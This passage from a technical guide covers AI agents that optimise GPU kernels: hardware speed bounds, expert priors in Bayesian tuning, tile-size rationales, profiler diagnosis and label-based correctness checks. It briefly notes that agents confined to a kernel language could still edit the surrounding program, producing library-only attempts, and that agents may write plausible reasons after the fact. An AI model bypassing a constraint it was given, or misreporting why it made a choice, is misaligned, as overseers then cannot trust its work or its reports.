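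μCUTLASS constrains only the code that an agent writes in it. The agent could still edit the surrounding program, and the 345 library-only attempts came from a μCUTLASS set-up. A team that wants every kernel to go through the language needs a separate check for that.

The hardware estimate is a lower bound on a kernel's run time, which Hari and colleagues call the *speed of light*. It is the larger of the minimum time needed to move the data and the minimum time needed to do the arithmetic. For example, moving 2 GB of data on a chip with a bandwidth of 2,000 GB per second takes at least 1 ms. If the arithmetic takes at least 0.4 ms, the kernel can't finish in less than 1 ms.

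Steering uses the gap g, which is the best time so far divided by the bound. The agent estimates the speedup S and the risks of each idea, then ranks the ideas by

S^(1 + max(0, log₁₀(g/5))) ÷ (implementation risk × performance risk).

For example, a bold idea might have an expected speedup of 3 and a combined risk of 3, and a safe one a speedup of 1.5 and a risk of 1. If the kernel is within five times the bound, the exponent is 1 and the safe idea scores higher, 1.5 to 1. The bold idea scores higher, 3 to 2.25, when the kernel is 50 times slower than the bound, because the exponent is then 2.

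The harness can use the same bound to stop work on a kernel once its time is within a chosen margin ε of the bound. With a margin of 25%, work on the kernel in the example would stop when its time reached 1.25 ms. Another rule stops work after w attempts without progress. Both rules apply only once the kernel is faster than PyTorch.

Hari and colleagues replayed their finished runs to see how many tokens these rules would have saved. The best settings for each set-up cut token use by 19 to 43% while keeping at least 95% of the speedup. They chose those settings after seeing the results, so a team choosing them in advance should expect somewhat worse results. With GPT-5.2 and a margin of 100%, stopping after four attempts without progress saved 61% of the tokens but kept only 85% of the speedup, while stopping after 16 saved 36% and kept 94%.

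The bound assumes that the chip reads each input only once, which may be impossible if the data don't fit in its caches. A bound calculated for 32-bit arithmetic also underestimates the speed possible for a kernel that is allowed to use 16-bit numbers. The engineer should check both assumptions before using the bound to end a run.

The condition about being faster than the reference is also worth keeping. Without it, a no-progress rule might have ended the Gated DeltaNet run while the agent was stuck, before the redesign that beat the reference.

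### Preferences that fade

Many of an expert's beliefs are too uncertain to be hard rules. For example, "widths near 64 usually work" is useful advice, but forbidding all other widths would be a mistake. *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or compute, offers a precise way to use such advice. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of the results, uses a formula to score how promising each untested setting looks, and tries the one with the highest score.

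Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, add the expert's belief to that score. The expert supplies a *prior* π(x), a probability distribution that is high where the best setting x is likely to be. At trial n, the method picks the setting that maximises

α(x) · π(x)^(β/n),

where α(x) is the ordinary score and β expresses how confident the expert is. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero. Any positive number raised to the power zero is 1, so the prior gradually stops mattering.

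Suppose the expert considers a tile width of 64 ten times as likely to be best as a width of 256, and β is 10. Based on the measurements, however, the ordinary score for 256 is three times as high as the score for 64. At trial 10 the exponent is 1, so the prior favours 64 by a factor of 10 and the search picks 64. At trial 20 the factor is about 3.2, which is still just enough for the search to pick 64. At trial 30 it has fallen to about 2.2, so the search tries 256.

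This works only if the prior is above zero everywhere, as Hvarfner and colleagues require. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so an expert who assigns a width zero probability has written a hard constraint, possibly without meaning to.

A wrong prior slows the search. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that πBO's worst-case loss at trial n is at most (max π ÷ min π)^(β/n) times that of the ordinary method. If the expert rates the most favoured setting 1,000 times as likely as the least favoured, and β is again 10, this factor is 1,000 at trial 10, about 2 at trial 100 and 1.07 at trial 1,000. The bound therefore guarantees very little until the search has run many trials.

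In practice the method recovered faster than that. When Hvarfner and colleagues gave it deliberately wrong priors, concentrated in the worst part of the search space, it did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation within 100 trials. With good priors, it got up to ten times closer to the optimum. On one image-recognition task it did better after four trials than the ordinary method after 50. The tests were on neural-network tuning and standard test functions, so they show how the formula behaves but not how good kernel engineers' priors are.

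### What "no harm" means

Few experts can write down a probability distribution over 13 settings. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) presents CoExBO, a method designed for laboratory scientists that needs simpler input. In each round, it shows the expert two candidates, one from the ordinary search and one that also takes the expert's earlier choices into account. The expert picks one to test, and the method updates its model of the expert's preferences.

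Adachi and colleagues say this method has a *no-harm guarantee*. They prove that, as the number of trials grows without limit, the bound on the method's error approaches the bound for the ordinary search, even if the expert's beliefs are wrong. The influence of those beliefs fades as γt² grows, where t is the number of trials, and the proof needs γt² to be much larger than 1. In their experiments γ was 0.01, so γt² was only 1 after ten trials and reached 100 after 100 trials.

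So the guarantee doesn't cover a search that stops after 20 trials, and Adachi and colleagues acknowledge that short-term performance may be worse than without the expert. The guarantee also doesn't cover the expert's time or settings that a hard constraint has already removed. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026), which borrows the mechanism, more cautiously calls the guarantee "asymptotic safety behavior".

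The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. When Adachi and colleagues simulated an expert who systematically chose the worse candidate, the result after 100 trials was within the margin of error of the ordinary search's result. They tested this on one function with ten repeats, so they could have missed a modest slowdown.

*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up method in which the expert accepts or rejects proposed trials. The algorithm uses the data to decide whether to follow the advice, so it doesn't need a fixed timetable for losing trust in the expert. Bad advice can't worsen the rate at which the search improves, but it can make the error bound larger by a constant factor, which grows with the initial trust in the expert. The expert also has fewer questions to answer as the method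 learns their views, which would suit an engineer with six hours a week.

For kernels, the guarantee is strongest when trials are quick, which is also when the expert's advice matters least. A tuner that measures a tile size in two seconds can run hundreds of trials in a morning, so it can recover from a bad prior and would probably find the answer without a good one. If each trial means running a whole model for an hour, a good prior could save days, but a bad one could use up the entire budget. The bioprocess paper cites an experiment consistent with this, in which experts helped most during early exploration and the algorithm alone was more efficient later. It is sensible for experts to state their preferences weakly, let the influence of those preferences fade during the search, and reserve firm rules for facts.

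### Hints in Triton tuning

*A Human–Machine Collaborative Tuning Framework for Triton Kernel Optimization on SIMD Platforms* (Zhou, Zhang and Xing) presents a simpler way for users to guide a tuner, for Triton kernels that run on CPUs rather than GPUs. The user adds a line to the kernel with the workload size, the maximum number of threads and the hardware name, and the framework converts these hints into search ranges.

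Suppose the user specifies AVX-512, an x86 instruction set extension with 512-bit vector registers, and the data are 32-bit numbers. Each register holds 16 numbers, so the framework considers only block widths that are multiples of 16. It also limits the number of threads to the number of blocks. For example, a 128×128 result cut into 64×64 blocks has four blocks, so the framework tries at most four threads.

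On an Intel processor, the kernels ran on average 31.7% faster than with Triton's own tuning, and search overhead was up to 75% lower. This is weaker evidence for human expertise than the word "collaborative" suggests, because the hints are mostly facts that software could look up, and much of the benefit may come from a search designed for CPUs. The framework does show how little an expert may need to write. Zhou and colleagues call the inputs hints, but the resulting ranges are hard constraints. If a user enters a maximum of four threads on a 12-thread machine, the search will never try five.

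### Finding out that a rule is too narrow

Triton's own tuning has such a restriction, though no user chose it. It picks block sizes by running the kernel on one thread, then reuses them when the kernel runs on many. Zhou and colleagues found that the best sizes change with the number of threads. On one matrix multiplication, the reused settings were 2.43 times as fast as a standard compiler's code, while settings chosen for the actual thread count were 3.10 times as fast. For a kernel that encodes word positions, the figures were 1.10 and 2.87. The restriction did not reduce speed in two of the 12 cases, so a team that tested only those two would have missed the problem.

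A rule about the programming language can do just as much harm. The agent in the Gated DeltaNet run switched to CUDA after estimating that Triton would be too slow. If the expert had required Triton because the team knows it well, the agent would probably have failed, and the log would have contained only a long series of good-faith attempts.

The search can't find a kernel it isn't allowed to try, so someone has to deliberately test kernels that the rule excludes. Suppose our engineer limits tile widths to 64 because wider tiles ran out of registers on last year's chip. The search measures 310 microseconds at a width of 16, 240 at 32 and 205 at 64, and reports 64 as the best. The times were still falling at the limit, so the obvious next step is to measure 128. If that takes 170 microseconds, the rule is out of date.

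With 13 settings the warning may be less obvious, and a small random sample outside the rule is more useful. If a fraction p of the excluded combinations of settings would beat the current best, the probability that k random trials include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 10%, 15 trials succeed 79% of the time and 30 trials 96%. For p = 1%, 15 trials succeed 14% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. If the sample turns up nothing better, the rule probably isn't excluding many better kernels, but it could still be excluding a rare excellent one.

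The sample should relax only the heuristic rules. In the Intel example, this means allowing workgroups with 16 threads or fewer but keeping the rules about divisibility and matrix instructions, since breaking those would only produce kernels that don't work. At the pace of the exhaustive search, 120 such trials would take about five minutes. File permissions and numerical tolerances should not change, and every candidate outside the heuristic rules has to pass the same tests as the others. The tuner should also be able to adjust the other settings, because a wider tile may perform poorly only when it has to use the thread count that suited a narrow one.

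Rules about structure need a longer test. The Gated DeltaNet redesign was slower at first, so a single measurement would have seemed to confirm that the old design was right. To test a rule such as "use only Triton", the engineer could let the agent work without it one night a month and compare the result with the best kernel from an ordinary night.

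## What a reason for a tile size should contain

Suppose the engineer drops last year's limit on tile widths, and the next morning's summary reports a new best kernel with 256×128 tiles. The agent explains that "larger tiles improve reuse". This is true in general, but an agent could say it about almost any large tile, including a slow one. *tritonBLAS* (Swann, Osama and colleagues, 2025), which presents an AMD library for matrix multiplication, gives the example of computing a 256×256 result on a GPU with 256 processors. Tiles of 16×16 give every processor one tile to compute. A single 256×256 tile reuses its data far more, but one processor does all the work while the other 255 are idle.

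The reason an agent gives for an optimisation decision is its *rationale*. A useful rationale is specific enough to turn out wrong, which takes six parts:

- *the choice*: the exact tile size and the settings that go with it;
- *the alternatives*: at least one tile size that the agent rejected;
- *the limiting resource*: what the agent believes is holding the kernel back, such as arithmetic or memory traffic;
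- *a predicted measurement*: a number that the agent writes down before the run;
- *the inputs*: the matrix shapes, number formats and chips for which the reason holds;
- *a refuting result*: a measurement that would make the agent withdraw the reason.

"Larger tiles improve reuse" hints at the limiting resource and leaves out the rest.

### Working out reuse, memory and rounds

An agent is tuning a kernel that multiplies two 3072×3072 matrices of 16-bit numbers on a GPU with 132 processors, as in a common version of NVIDIA's H100. It has to choose between tiles of 256×128 and 128×128.

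*Arithmetic intensity* measures reuse as the number of operations per byte loaded. Call the tile's height Tm, its width Tn and the number of bytes per input b. At each step along the dimension that the multiplication sums over, the processor loads Tm numbers from one matrix and Tn from the other, or (Tm + Tn)·b bytes. It multiplies each of the Tm numbers by each of the Tn numbers and adds the products to running totals, which takes 2·Tm·Tn operations. The intensity is therefore

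2·Tm·Tn ÷ ((Tm + Tn)·b).

The agent was right that the larger tile reuses data more. With two bytes per number, the 256×128 tile does 65,536 ÷ 768 = 85.3 operations per byte loaded, and the 128×128 tile does 32,768 ÷ 512 = 64. Over the whole multiplication, the large tiles load about 0.68 GB and the small ones about 0.91 GB, a third more.

The tiles also have to fit in shared memory. Suppose the kernel loads slices 64 numbers deep and has three buffers, so that new slices can arrive while it works on the current one. The buffers take (Tm + Tn) × 64 × 2 × 3 bytes, which is 147,456 for the large tile and 98,304 for the small one. Both fit, because a block of threads on an H100 can use up to 227 KB, or 232,448 bytes, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture*.

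The small tile takes less time when the work is divided among the processors, although the large one has looked better so far. The output contains 12 × 24 = 288 large tiles or 24 × 24 = 576 small ones, and the chip can work on only 132 at once if each processor takes one tile at a time. The large tiles therefore need three rounds, with only 24 processors busy in the last, and the small tiles need five. Since a large tile contains twice as much arithmetic, three rounds of large tiles take 6 units of time, while five rounds of small tiles take 5.

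A nearly empty last round can be very wasteful. NVIDIA measured this on an A100, which has 108 processors, using 256×128 tiles. A 2304×1536 output has exactly 108 tiles and needs one round. Widening the output to 1544, an increase of half a percent, adds nine tiles, which need a second round and roughly double the running time.

### Two complete rationales

If arithmetic limits the kernel, the small tile should take 17% less time than the large one, because 5 units is 17% less than 6. If loading data limits the kernel, the large tile should be faster. Its advantage would be about 10% if each processor has its own maximum loading rate, and 25% if all the processors share one fixed rate.

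The intensities aren't enough to determine which limit applies. Both are below even the older V100's 139 operations per byte, so both tiles would be memory limited if every load went to main memory. But neighbouring tiles use the same rows and columns, so the cache serves many of the loads. Swann and colleagues estimate that when a group of tiles p high and q wide runs at the same time, p·Tm + q·Tn of its p·q·(Tm + Tn) loads go to main memory. For 132 large tiles in a 12×11 group, that is 4,480 out of 50,688, or about 9%.

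This estimate assumes that the tiles run in step and that their data fit in the cache. If it is roughly right, main memory is probably not the limit, but the path from the cache to the processors could be. The agent has to profile the kernel to find out. Until then, it could reasonably write either of these rationales:

| Part | Rationale for 128×128 | Rationale for 256×128 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 128×128 tiles, 64 deep, three buffers | 256×128 tiles, 64 deep, three buffers |
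| Alternative | 256×128, which takes 6 units of arithmetic time instead of 5 | 128×128, which loads a third more data |
| Limiting resource | The units that do the matrix arithmetic | The path that carries tiles from the cache into shared memory |
| Predicted measurement | 17% less time than 256×128, with the matrix units near their peak rate during full rounds | 10 to 25% less time than 128×128, with cache traffic near its peak |
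| Inputs | 3072×3072 output, 16-bit inputs, 132 processors | The same, plus other outputs where large tiles take no more than 6/5 of the small tiles' arithmetic time |
| Refuting result | 256×128 is at least as fast, or the matrix units often wait for data | 128×128 is at least as fast, or cache traffic stays well below its peak |

The two rationales can't both be right, so timing both tiles will refute at least one of them. It won't prove the other, because a tile can be faster for a reason the agent didn't think of.

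One such reason comes from the assumption that each processor works on one tile at a time. An H100 processor has 228 KB (233,472 bytes) of shared memory. Two large tiles would need 294,912 bytes, so they can't share a processor. Two small tiles would need only 196,608 bytes, so they might. Sharing wouldn't finish the arithmetic any sooner, because some processors would still have five small tiles to compute. But a processor could work on one tile while the other waited for data, so the small tile might be faster even though loading was slow.

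The profiler can show this through *occupancy*. Modular's *streaming multiprocessors*, a page in a GPU handbook, defines it as the number of active warps (groups of 32 threads) on a processor divided by the maximum it supports. If each tile uses eight warps and the processor supports 64, occupancy is 12.5% with one tile on the processor and up to 25% with two.

The agent should also state its assumption that a large tile takes twice as long as a small one. NVIDIA lists 256×128 among the most efficient tiles in its library, so the true ratio may be lower. Three rounds of large tiles are faster than five rounds of small ones if a large tile takes less than 5/3 (about 1.67) times as long. The count also depends on a single processor computing each tile from start to finish. Swann and colleagues' library can use Stream-K to spread work more evenly across processors, which would shrink the small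 tile's advantage.

The part about inputs deserves the most attention, because the small tile's advantage in arithmetic depends on the exact size of the output. If the output shrinks from 3072×3072 to 2816×3072, the large tiles fill exactly two rounds and the small ones exactly four. Both then take 4 units, and the large tile's better reuse could make it faster. The two tiles also tie on square outputs of width 2048, 4096 and 8192, and on the original 3072×3072 output on an A100, where each takes 6 units. An agent that tested only the case where the small tile has the advantage and recorded "128×128 is best for matrix multiplication" would mislead whoever tuned the next kernel.

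### Calculating the limiting resource

Swann and colleagues' library, tritonBLAS, does this kind of calculation automatically. It estimates the time for one tile as

first load + final write + (steps − 1) × the larger of arithmetic time and loading time per step,

and multiplies the result by the number of rounds. The arithmetic and loading times go into a maximum rather than a sum because the processor can load the next slice while it works on the current one. The loading time is in turn the largest of several times, one for each level of memory. An engineer can therefore trace a choice back to the resource that the model treats as the limit.

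Knowing the limit matters because different limits call for different changes. If cache bandwidth is the problem, Swann and colleagues recommend reusing more data in shared memory, which usually means larger tiles. If too few processors are busy, they recommend splitting the sum or changing the tile size, which usually means choosing smaller tiles. An agent told only that a kernel is slow could easily change the tile size in the wrong direction.

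In a test on 150,000 matrix shapes, tritonBLAS chose tiles that reached 94.7% of the performance of the best found by exhaustive search. It took less than 80 microseconds to choose among 75 settings, while compiling and timing them took at least 12 seconds and, for the largest matrices, 23 minutes. An agent could therefore add the model's estimates to its rationale in almost no time. But Swann and colleagues designed the model to rank tiles, not to predict running times accurately, so the engineer shouldn't treat its time estimates as firm predictions. The model also covers only matrix multiplication, so it would need changes to work for the legal company's attention kernel.

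### The records that agents keep

Few published agents record all six parts. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), the model is prompted to write a single comment line that names the optimisation and explains why it should help. In later rounds, it is given each hypothesis with its outcome (a compilation failure, a wrong answer or a measured speedup). One line per attempt is sensible for an agent that makes 300 attempts a night, and the engineer could ask for a full rationale only when a kernel becomes a finalist.

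*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes Atrex-Kernel-Agent, which has stricter rules about evidence. The agent must take every hardware figure from a curated knowledge base, cite it, and justify every change with profiler evidence. In the 3072×3072 example, having to look up the number of processors would keep an agent from misremembering 132 as 108 and so missing the small tile's advantage.

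Baidu's team condensed profiler output into *decision records*. As *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* describes them, they cover:

- the kernel that takes the most time, and the kind of input;
- the type of bottleneck and the limiting resource;
- occupancy, throughput and the number of rounds, which profilers call *waves*;
- how much room for improvement remains.

The agents also had to attach a reason to the decision that ended each round of the search.

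A Gated DeltaNet kernel in one of the published profiles had the same problem as the large tile in our example. Its work filled only 1.73 rounds, so part of the GPU was idle in the second. Occupancy alone would not have revealed the problem, because it was high, at about 83%, but arithmetic and memory throughput were only 44% and 52% of their peaks. The team concluded that replacing the kernel was unlikely to help across all inputs and kept separate versions for different batch sizes.

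Earlier tuning had improved the kernel that scores tokens. But in a profile of the token-picking operation on the largest input, the kernel that selects the winning tokens took 55% of the GPU time. It ran as a single block of threads, which left almost the whole chip idle, so the team named it as the next target.

Baidu's explanation of why a tile width of 32 was slower involves a trade-off similar to the one in the 3072×3072 example, where going from small to large tiles doubles the work per tile but reduces the rounds only from five to three. The explanation is good, but explaining a result is much easier than predicting it, and the paper reports no prediction from before the test.

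PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a system that records a diagnosis and an expectation. One agent profiles the kernel, and another identifies the bottleneck and cites the hardware counters that support each suspected cause. In a sample diagnosis, memory throughput was at 70.3% of its peak and arithmetic at 45.2%. About 38% of stalls came from waiting for memory, and occupancy was only 30%. Another agent recommended keeping more loads in progress and using fewer registers per thread, so that more threads could run while others waited.

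After each test, the system compares the expected outcome with the actual one. In one sample, the agent expected a change to reduce stalls, but the running time rose by 37.4%, from 1.091 to 1.500 ms. The change had doubled one tile dimension from 128 to 256 and the depth from 32 to 64, which made one matrix's slice four times as large. The record marks the diagnosis as correct and the fix as ineffective. Keeping these judgements separate is useful because memory can be the bottleneck even if a larger tile is the wrong remedy. But the agent's expectation included no number, and it changed several settings at once, so its explanation that occupancy probably fell is another hypothesis to test.

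PyTorch also reports a case in which a rule like "larger tiles improve reuse" led to a slower kernel. The task was to multiply a matrix with 2,048 rows and about a million columns by a vector. A model without profiler feedback relied on the idea that bigger blocks improve bandwidth, and its best kernel took 3.20 ms. KernelAgent, which used profiles, reached 1.95 ms, slightly faster than the 2.09 ms from PyTorch's own compiler. KernelAgent also ran four workers in parallel, so the profiles may not explain all of the improvement.

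The intensity formula shows why bigger blocks helped so little here. A vector is a matrix of width 1, so a tile of 32 rows does 0.97 operations per byte and a tile of 128 rows does 0.99. The kernel uses each matrix entry only once, so there is almost no data to reuse. KernelAgent's best design gave each block of threads a single row. The formula gives this design a lower intensity, 0.5, because every row has to load the vector again. It was still the fastest, probably because the 2 MB vector stayed in the cache, and the formula treats loads from the cache and from main memory alike. An agent that stated this assumption in its rationale could check it when the prediction failed.

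Hari and colleagues' agent comes closer to a numerical prediction because it estimates the speedup from each idea and uses the estimates to rank them. It also explains which bottleneck each idea should relieve and how. Afterwards it compares the expected and actual results and saves the lessons for later tasks. None of these published formats appears to require a statement, before the run, of what result would refute the reason, though adding one would take a single line.

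### When the program is the explanation

An agent can also write a program that chooses tile sizes, which lets engineers read the rule. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, did this for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. Language models proposed changes to a *tiling heuristic*, a program that takes the matrix shapes and returns a tile size. The system timed the results on real TPUs and developed the faster versions further. As with a Halide schedule, a bad version could make the kernel slower but could not make its output wrong.

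Google collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the other half tested whether the heuristic worked on new shapes. The kernel ran on average 23% faster than with the heuristic that experts had written. That average covers all the kernels, so it may include shapes that guided the search. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the speedup reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of training time. The work took days instead of months, and Google put the new heuristic into production.

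A readable heuristic covers some parts of a rationale very well. An engineer can run it on any shape, see which tile it picks and find the size at which it switches to another. Google doesn't seem to have published the tiling code, but it did publish a scoring function that AlphaEvolve wrote to assign jobs to computers in its data centres. If a job would use a fraction c of a computer's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the score is

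−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the computer with the highest score. A computer where both fractions are 0.5 scores −3. One where they are 0.2 and 0.8 scores −5.25, even though the fractions have the same sum. The function therefore favours computers where the job would use similar shares of both resources. Google preferred it to a system based on deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read, debug and predict it more easily.

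But a program can be easy to understand and still contain no reason for what it does. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write heuristics for compilers. One heuristic was supposed to set the order in which the compiler considers variables when assigning registers. The search ended with a function that gives every variable the same priority, and it performed almost as well as the elaborate human-written rules. The function just returns a constant, but the researchers had to work out for themselves that the order in which variables joined the queue was already good enough.

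Short code can also seem easier to maintain than it is. Another Magellan heuristic decides when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. It has 143 lines, while the hand-written version has 2,115, and it produced programs that were 5% smaller. Chen, Novikov and colleagues warn that it has a narrower purpose than the code it replaced, and that a heuristic for both size and speed might be longer.

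The engineer could ask for both a program and a rationale. For the matrix multiplication, the program might count the rounds for both tiles and pick the smaller one, 128×128, only when its total arithmetic is lower. It would choose the smaller tile for a 3072×3072 output and the larger one for 2816×3072. A comment in the code should state the assumption that arithmetic limits the kernel's speed and give the predicted 17% saving at 3072×3072, so that whoever moves the kernel to a new chip knows which measurement to repeat.

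## Testing whether the reason is true

Suppose the agent predicts that a taller tile will relieve the cache and cut the running time by 15 to 25%. The new kernel turns out to be 20% faster. The engineer still has three questions to ask:

- Is the kernel really faster?
- Is the stated cause right?
- Did that reason actually lead the agent to choose this tile?

A speedup shows only that the kernel is faster. Another change in the same candidate may have saved the time, or the tile may have helped in a way the agent didn't think of. Even a correct explanation may have played no part in the choice if the agent tried a dozen tiles, kept the fastest and then wrote down a plausible reason.

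A wrong explanation does damage when the engineer turns it into a rule for the next search or the agent applies it to another kernel, even though it doesn't make the current kernel any slower.

### Checking the stated cause

The legal-documents company's attention kernel works through a text in tiles of queries. For each tile, it reads the keys and values of the whole text, which are the data it compares and combines with the queries. If the text has N tokens, each vector has d two-byte numbers and a tile holds h queries, the kernel makes N/h passes over 4Nd bytes, or

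4N²d/h bytes

in total for one attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run side by side). With 8,192 tokens and vectors of 128 numbers, that is 537 MB for tiles of 64 queries and 268 MB for tiles of 128.

The agent doubles the tile height from 64 to 128 and, in the same candidate, adds a third buffer so that the kernel can fetch data further ahead. The kernel's run time falls from 400 to 320 microseconds, and the agent explains that cache traffic had been limiting the kernel's speed.

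The quickest check is to compare the predicted counters with the measured ones. The profiler confirms that the traffic halved, but this is weak evidence, because a taller tile halves the traffic whether or not traffic was slowing the kernel down. The cache's rate before the change, as a share of its peak, is more useful. If it was at 95%, the explanation looks good, and if it was at 20%, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. Here it was at 60%, which is inconclusive.

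The engineer therefore changes one factor at a time. Two changes make four combinations, all of which are worth running because a taller tile might help only with a third buffer.

| Tile height | Two buffers | Three buffers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 400 µs | 331 µs |
| 128 | 388 µs | 320 µs |

The third buffer saves 68 or 69 microseconds, and the taller tile saves only 11 or 12. The agent's predictions about traffic and time both came true, but its explanation was mostly wrong. The kernel had probably been waiting for each slice of data to arrive, not running out of bandwidth.

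A taller tile also affects register use and how evenly the processors share the work, so the engineer should check those counters too.

Timing the kernel at several nearby tile sizes is a harder test, because the explanation has to fit all the results. Suppose that, with three buffers, tile heights of 32, 64, 128 and 256 take 339, 331, 320 and 405 microseconds. Traffic falls by a factor of four between 32 and 128, but the time falls by only about 6%. At 256 the traffic halves again, but the kernel slows down because the threads run out of registers. These times would rule out traffic as the kernel's limit.

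In Chen and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet run, the agent did a sweep of this kind, varying the tile sizes and thread counts of its Triton version. It found a fixed overhead at every step in one kernel and a shortage of registers in another, so it gave up on Triton instead of looking for a better tile size.

A *probe kernel* is a small program that runs only the suspected operation. For the attention kernel, a probe could load the same keys and values without doing any arithmetic. If that takes 110 microseconds, loading alone can't explain a running time of 320 microseconds. Because nothing uses the loaded data, the engineer has to check that the compiler hasn't deleted the loads. Chen and colleagues' agent wrote probes to measure the speed of the chip's matrix instructions before starting its CUDA version, and later wrote others to check how the newer matrix unit arranges its data.

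The last check is to repeat the comparison on another input size, preferably one where the explanation implies a different result. If the third buffer helps by fetching data early, it should make no difference for a text of 128 tokens, because the kernel loads keys and values in slices of 64 tokens and two buffers already hold the whole text. If the version with three buffers is still faster, the speedup has another cause, perhaps a difference in the compiled code.

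All these comparisons need timings from the same session on the same GPU. One of Chen and colleagues' reference kernels took between 1,456 and 1,676 microseconds in different batches, a spread of 15% with no change to the code. Agents also make mistakes when they time their own work. In one session with an older model, Opus 4.8, the agent mistook a timer's milliseconds for microseconds.

### The blocked buffer in FlashAttention-4

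Chen and colleagues' best example of a diagnosis is from the backward pass of attention, the step in training that works out how each input should change. They asked Fable 5.1 to beat FlashAttention-4, an expert-written kernel that the agent could run but not read. The agent worked for four hours without human help.

The first version of the kernel took 2,771 microseconds, about 80% slower than the reference. The agent used the profiler to see why threads were stalling, added switches to turn off parts of the kernel, and counted the clock cycles in each stage. The matrix multiplications alone needed only about 830 microseconds, so they couldn't be the main problem. Most of the time was spent on the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights) and on adding up the gradient for the queries.

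Many blocks of threads each compute part of the gradient for the same query, and the kernel has to sum the parts, a step called a *reduction*. The agent moved this step to the chip's bulk-copy unit and reused some on-chip memory. After 2.5 hours, these changes had brought the running time down to about 1,320 microseconds.

Then the search stalled. Over the next 1.4 hours, more than a dozen versions improved the time only to 1,278. At this point the agent stopped trying variations and ran experiments to find the cause:

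- A probe showed that the copy unit could add only 25 to 30 bytes per clock cycle on each processor.
- Another measurement showed that the kernel needed roughly 2,800 cycles to free a *staging buffer*, the piece of shared memory that holds data on its way in or out.
- With the reduction switched off, the main kernel took 931 microseconds.

The version without the reduction gives wrong answers, but it was the most informative run of the session because it showed how much time the reduction and everything waiting for it added. Together, the three results pointed to one cause. The reduction was using a staging buffer that the kernel also needed for incoming data, so new data had to wait until the buffer was free.

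The agent gave the reduction its own 32 KB buffer and moved the incoming loads to a different mechanism, which left the copy unit free for the reduction. The time fell from 1,278 to 1,166 microseconds with this version, after more than a dozen versions had together cut it by about 40 microseconds. When Chen and colleagues timed the final kernel themselves, it took 1,321 microseconds and FlashAttention-4 took 1,676.

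The evidence for the diagnosis is good but incomplete. Switching off the reduction saved up to 347 microseconds, and the fix recovered 112 of them, about a third. The rest may be time spent on the reduction itself, which a correct kernel can't avoid. The fix also combined two changes, so separate tests would be needed to tell whether the separate buffer or the new loading mechanism mattered more. Each of these sessions tuned for a single input size, so the run doesn't show whether the same buffer is a problem for shorter texts.

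An engineer who copies the method should check the compiled code after disabling a step. If nothing else uses the result of an earlier calculation, the compiler may delete that calculation too, which makes the disabled step seem to take more time than it does.

### Labels that follow the data

Some reasons are about correctness rather than speed. An agent might write that a new memory layout is safe because each multiplication still uses the right numbers. Software can check a reason like this without running the kernel.

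*Ave* (Mai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for kernels on AMD's MI300X. AVE has four parts: labels, assertions, a compiler that follows the labels, and a solver that looks for violations.

A *label* records where a number came from. Attention multiplies each query by each key, and the two numbers in every product must have the same position in their vectors. They must also belong to matching heads. Often several query heads share one key head, so AVE labels a key with

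(key head, position)

and a query with

(query head ÷ queries per key head, position),

rounding the division down. If eight query heads share each key head, query heads 0 to 7 all get the number 0 and match key head 0.

An *assertion* in the kernel requires the two labels to be equal when the data are multiplied. The compiler follows the labels as data moves from main memory to shared memory and registers, no matter how the agent has rearranged it. If two branches of the program could deliver data with different labels, the compiler replaces those labels with a conflict marker that matches nothing. Constants, such as the zeros that fill the edge of a tile, match any label. The labels exist only during compilation, so they don't slow down the finished kernel.

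The *solver* then looks for a case in which the labels differ. Suppose a multiplication sums over 64 positions, and eight threads take eight steps each. At step j, thread t reads position 8j + t from the first matrix but, after a layout change, reads position 8t + j from the second. The solver looks for values of j and t between 0 and 7 for which these positions differ. It could find that thread 0 at step 1 reads position 8 from the first matrix and position 1 from the second. This *counterexample* identifies the thread and step at which the reads don't match. A test that filled both matrices with ones would miss the bug, because every product would still be 1.

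Mai and colleagues give a very similar real case. An agent copied the keys into shared memory but then read them using the old layout. The kernel compiled, but AVE rejected it before any test ran and reported that the key and query labels disagreed for thread 0 at loop step 1. A failed test would have shown only that the output was wrong. In the next round, the agent read the keys through the correct layout, and the kernel passed. AVE's check takes 10 to 40 milliseconds for attention kernels.

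To measure how much this helps, Mai and colleagues picked 60 KernelBench tasks and asked for three difficult optimisations in each. A task counted as a success only if the agent applied all three in a valid kernel.

| Model | Successes without labels | Successes with labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 | 42 |

The labels more than doubled the strongest model's success rate and raised the other two models' rates to almost the same level. The weaker models gained most, as they did with μCUTLASS.

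In one experiment, an attention kernel reached 588 trillion operations per second with the full system and 194 without the labels. That difference is larger than labels would make to a typical kernel, because the five optimisations had to be applied in a fixed order. The agent without labels got stuck on the first, so it missed the gains from the other four.

AVE does not choose tile sizes, which Mai and colleagues leave to the agent that plans the optimisations and to a knowledge base that experts curate. AVE checks only what the assertions cover. An agent writes the assertions from templates, and a kernel with none can still go on to the ordinary tests. AVE does not follow labels through data that the kernel writes to main memory. It also merges branches instead of examining each path, so it may report a conflict that could never occur in a real run.

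The labels refer to positions in the original matrices, so the requirement that the right numbers be paired stays the same at every tile size in a sweep.

### Making hardware decisions visible

In the FlashAttention-4 case, the agent needed several experiments to discover that two operations were competing for a buffer. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which such decisions must be stated explicitly in the kernel.

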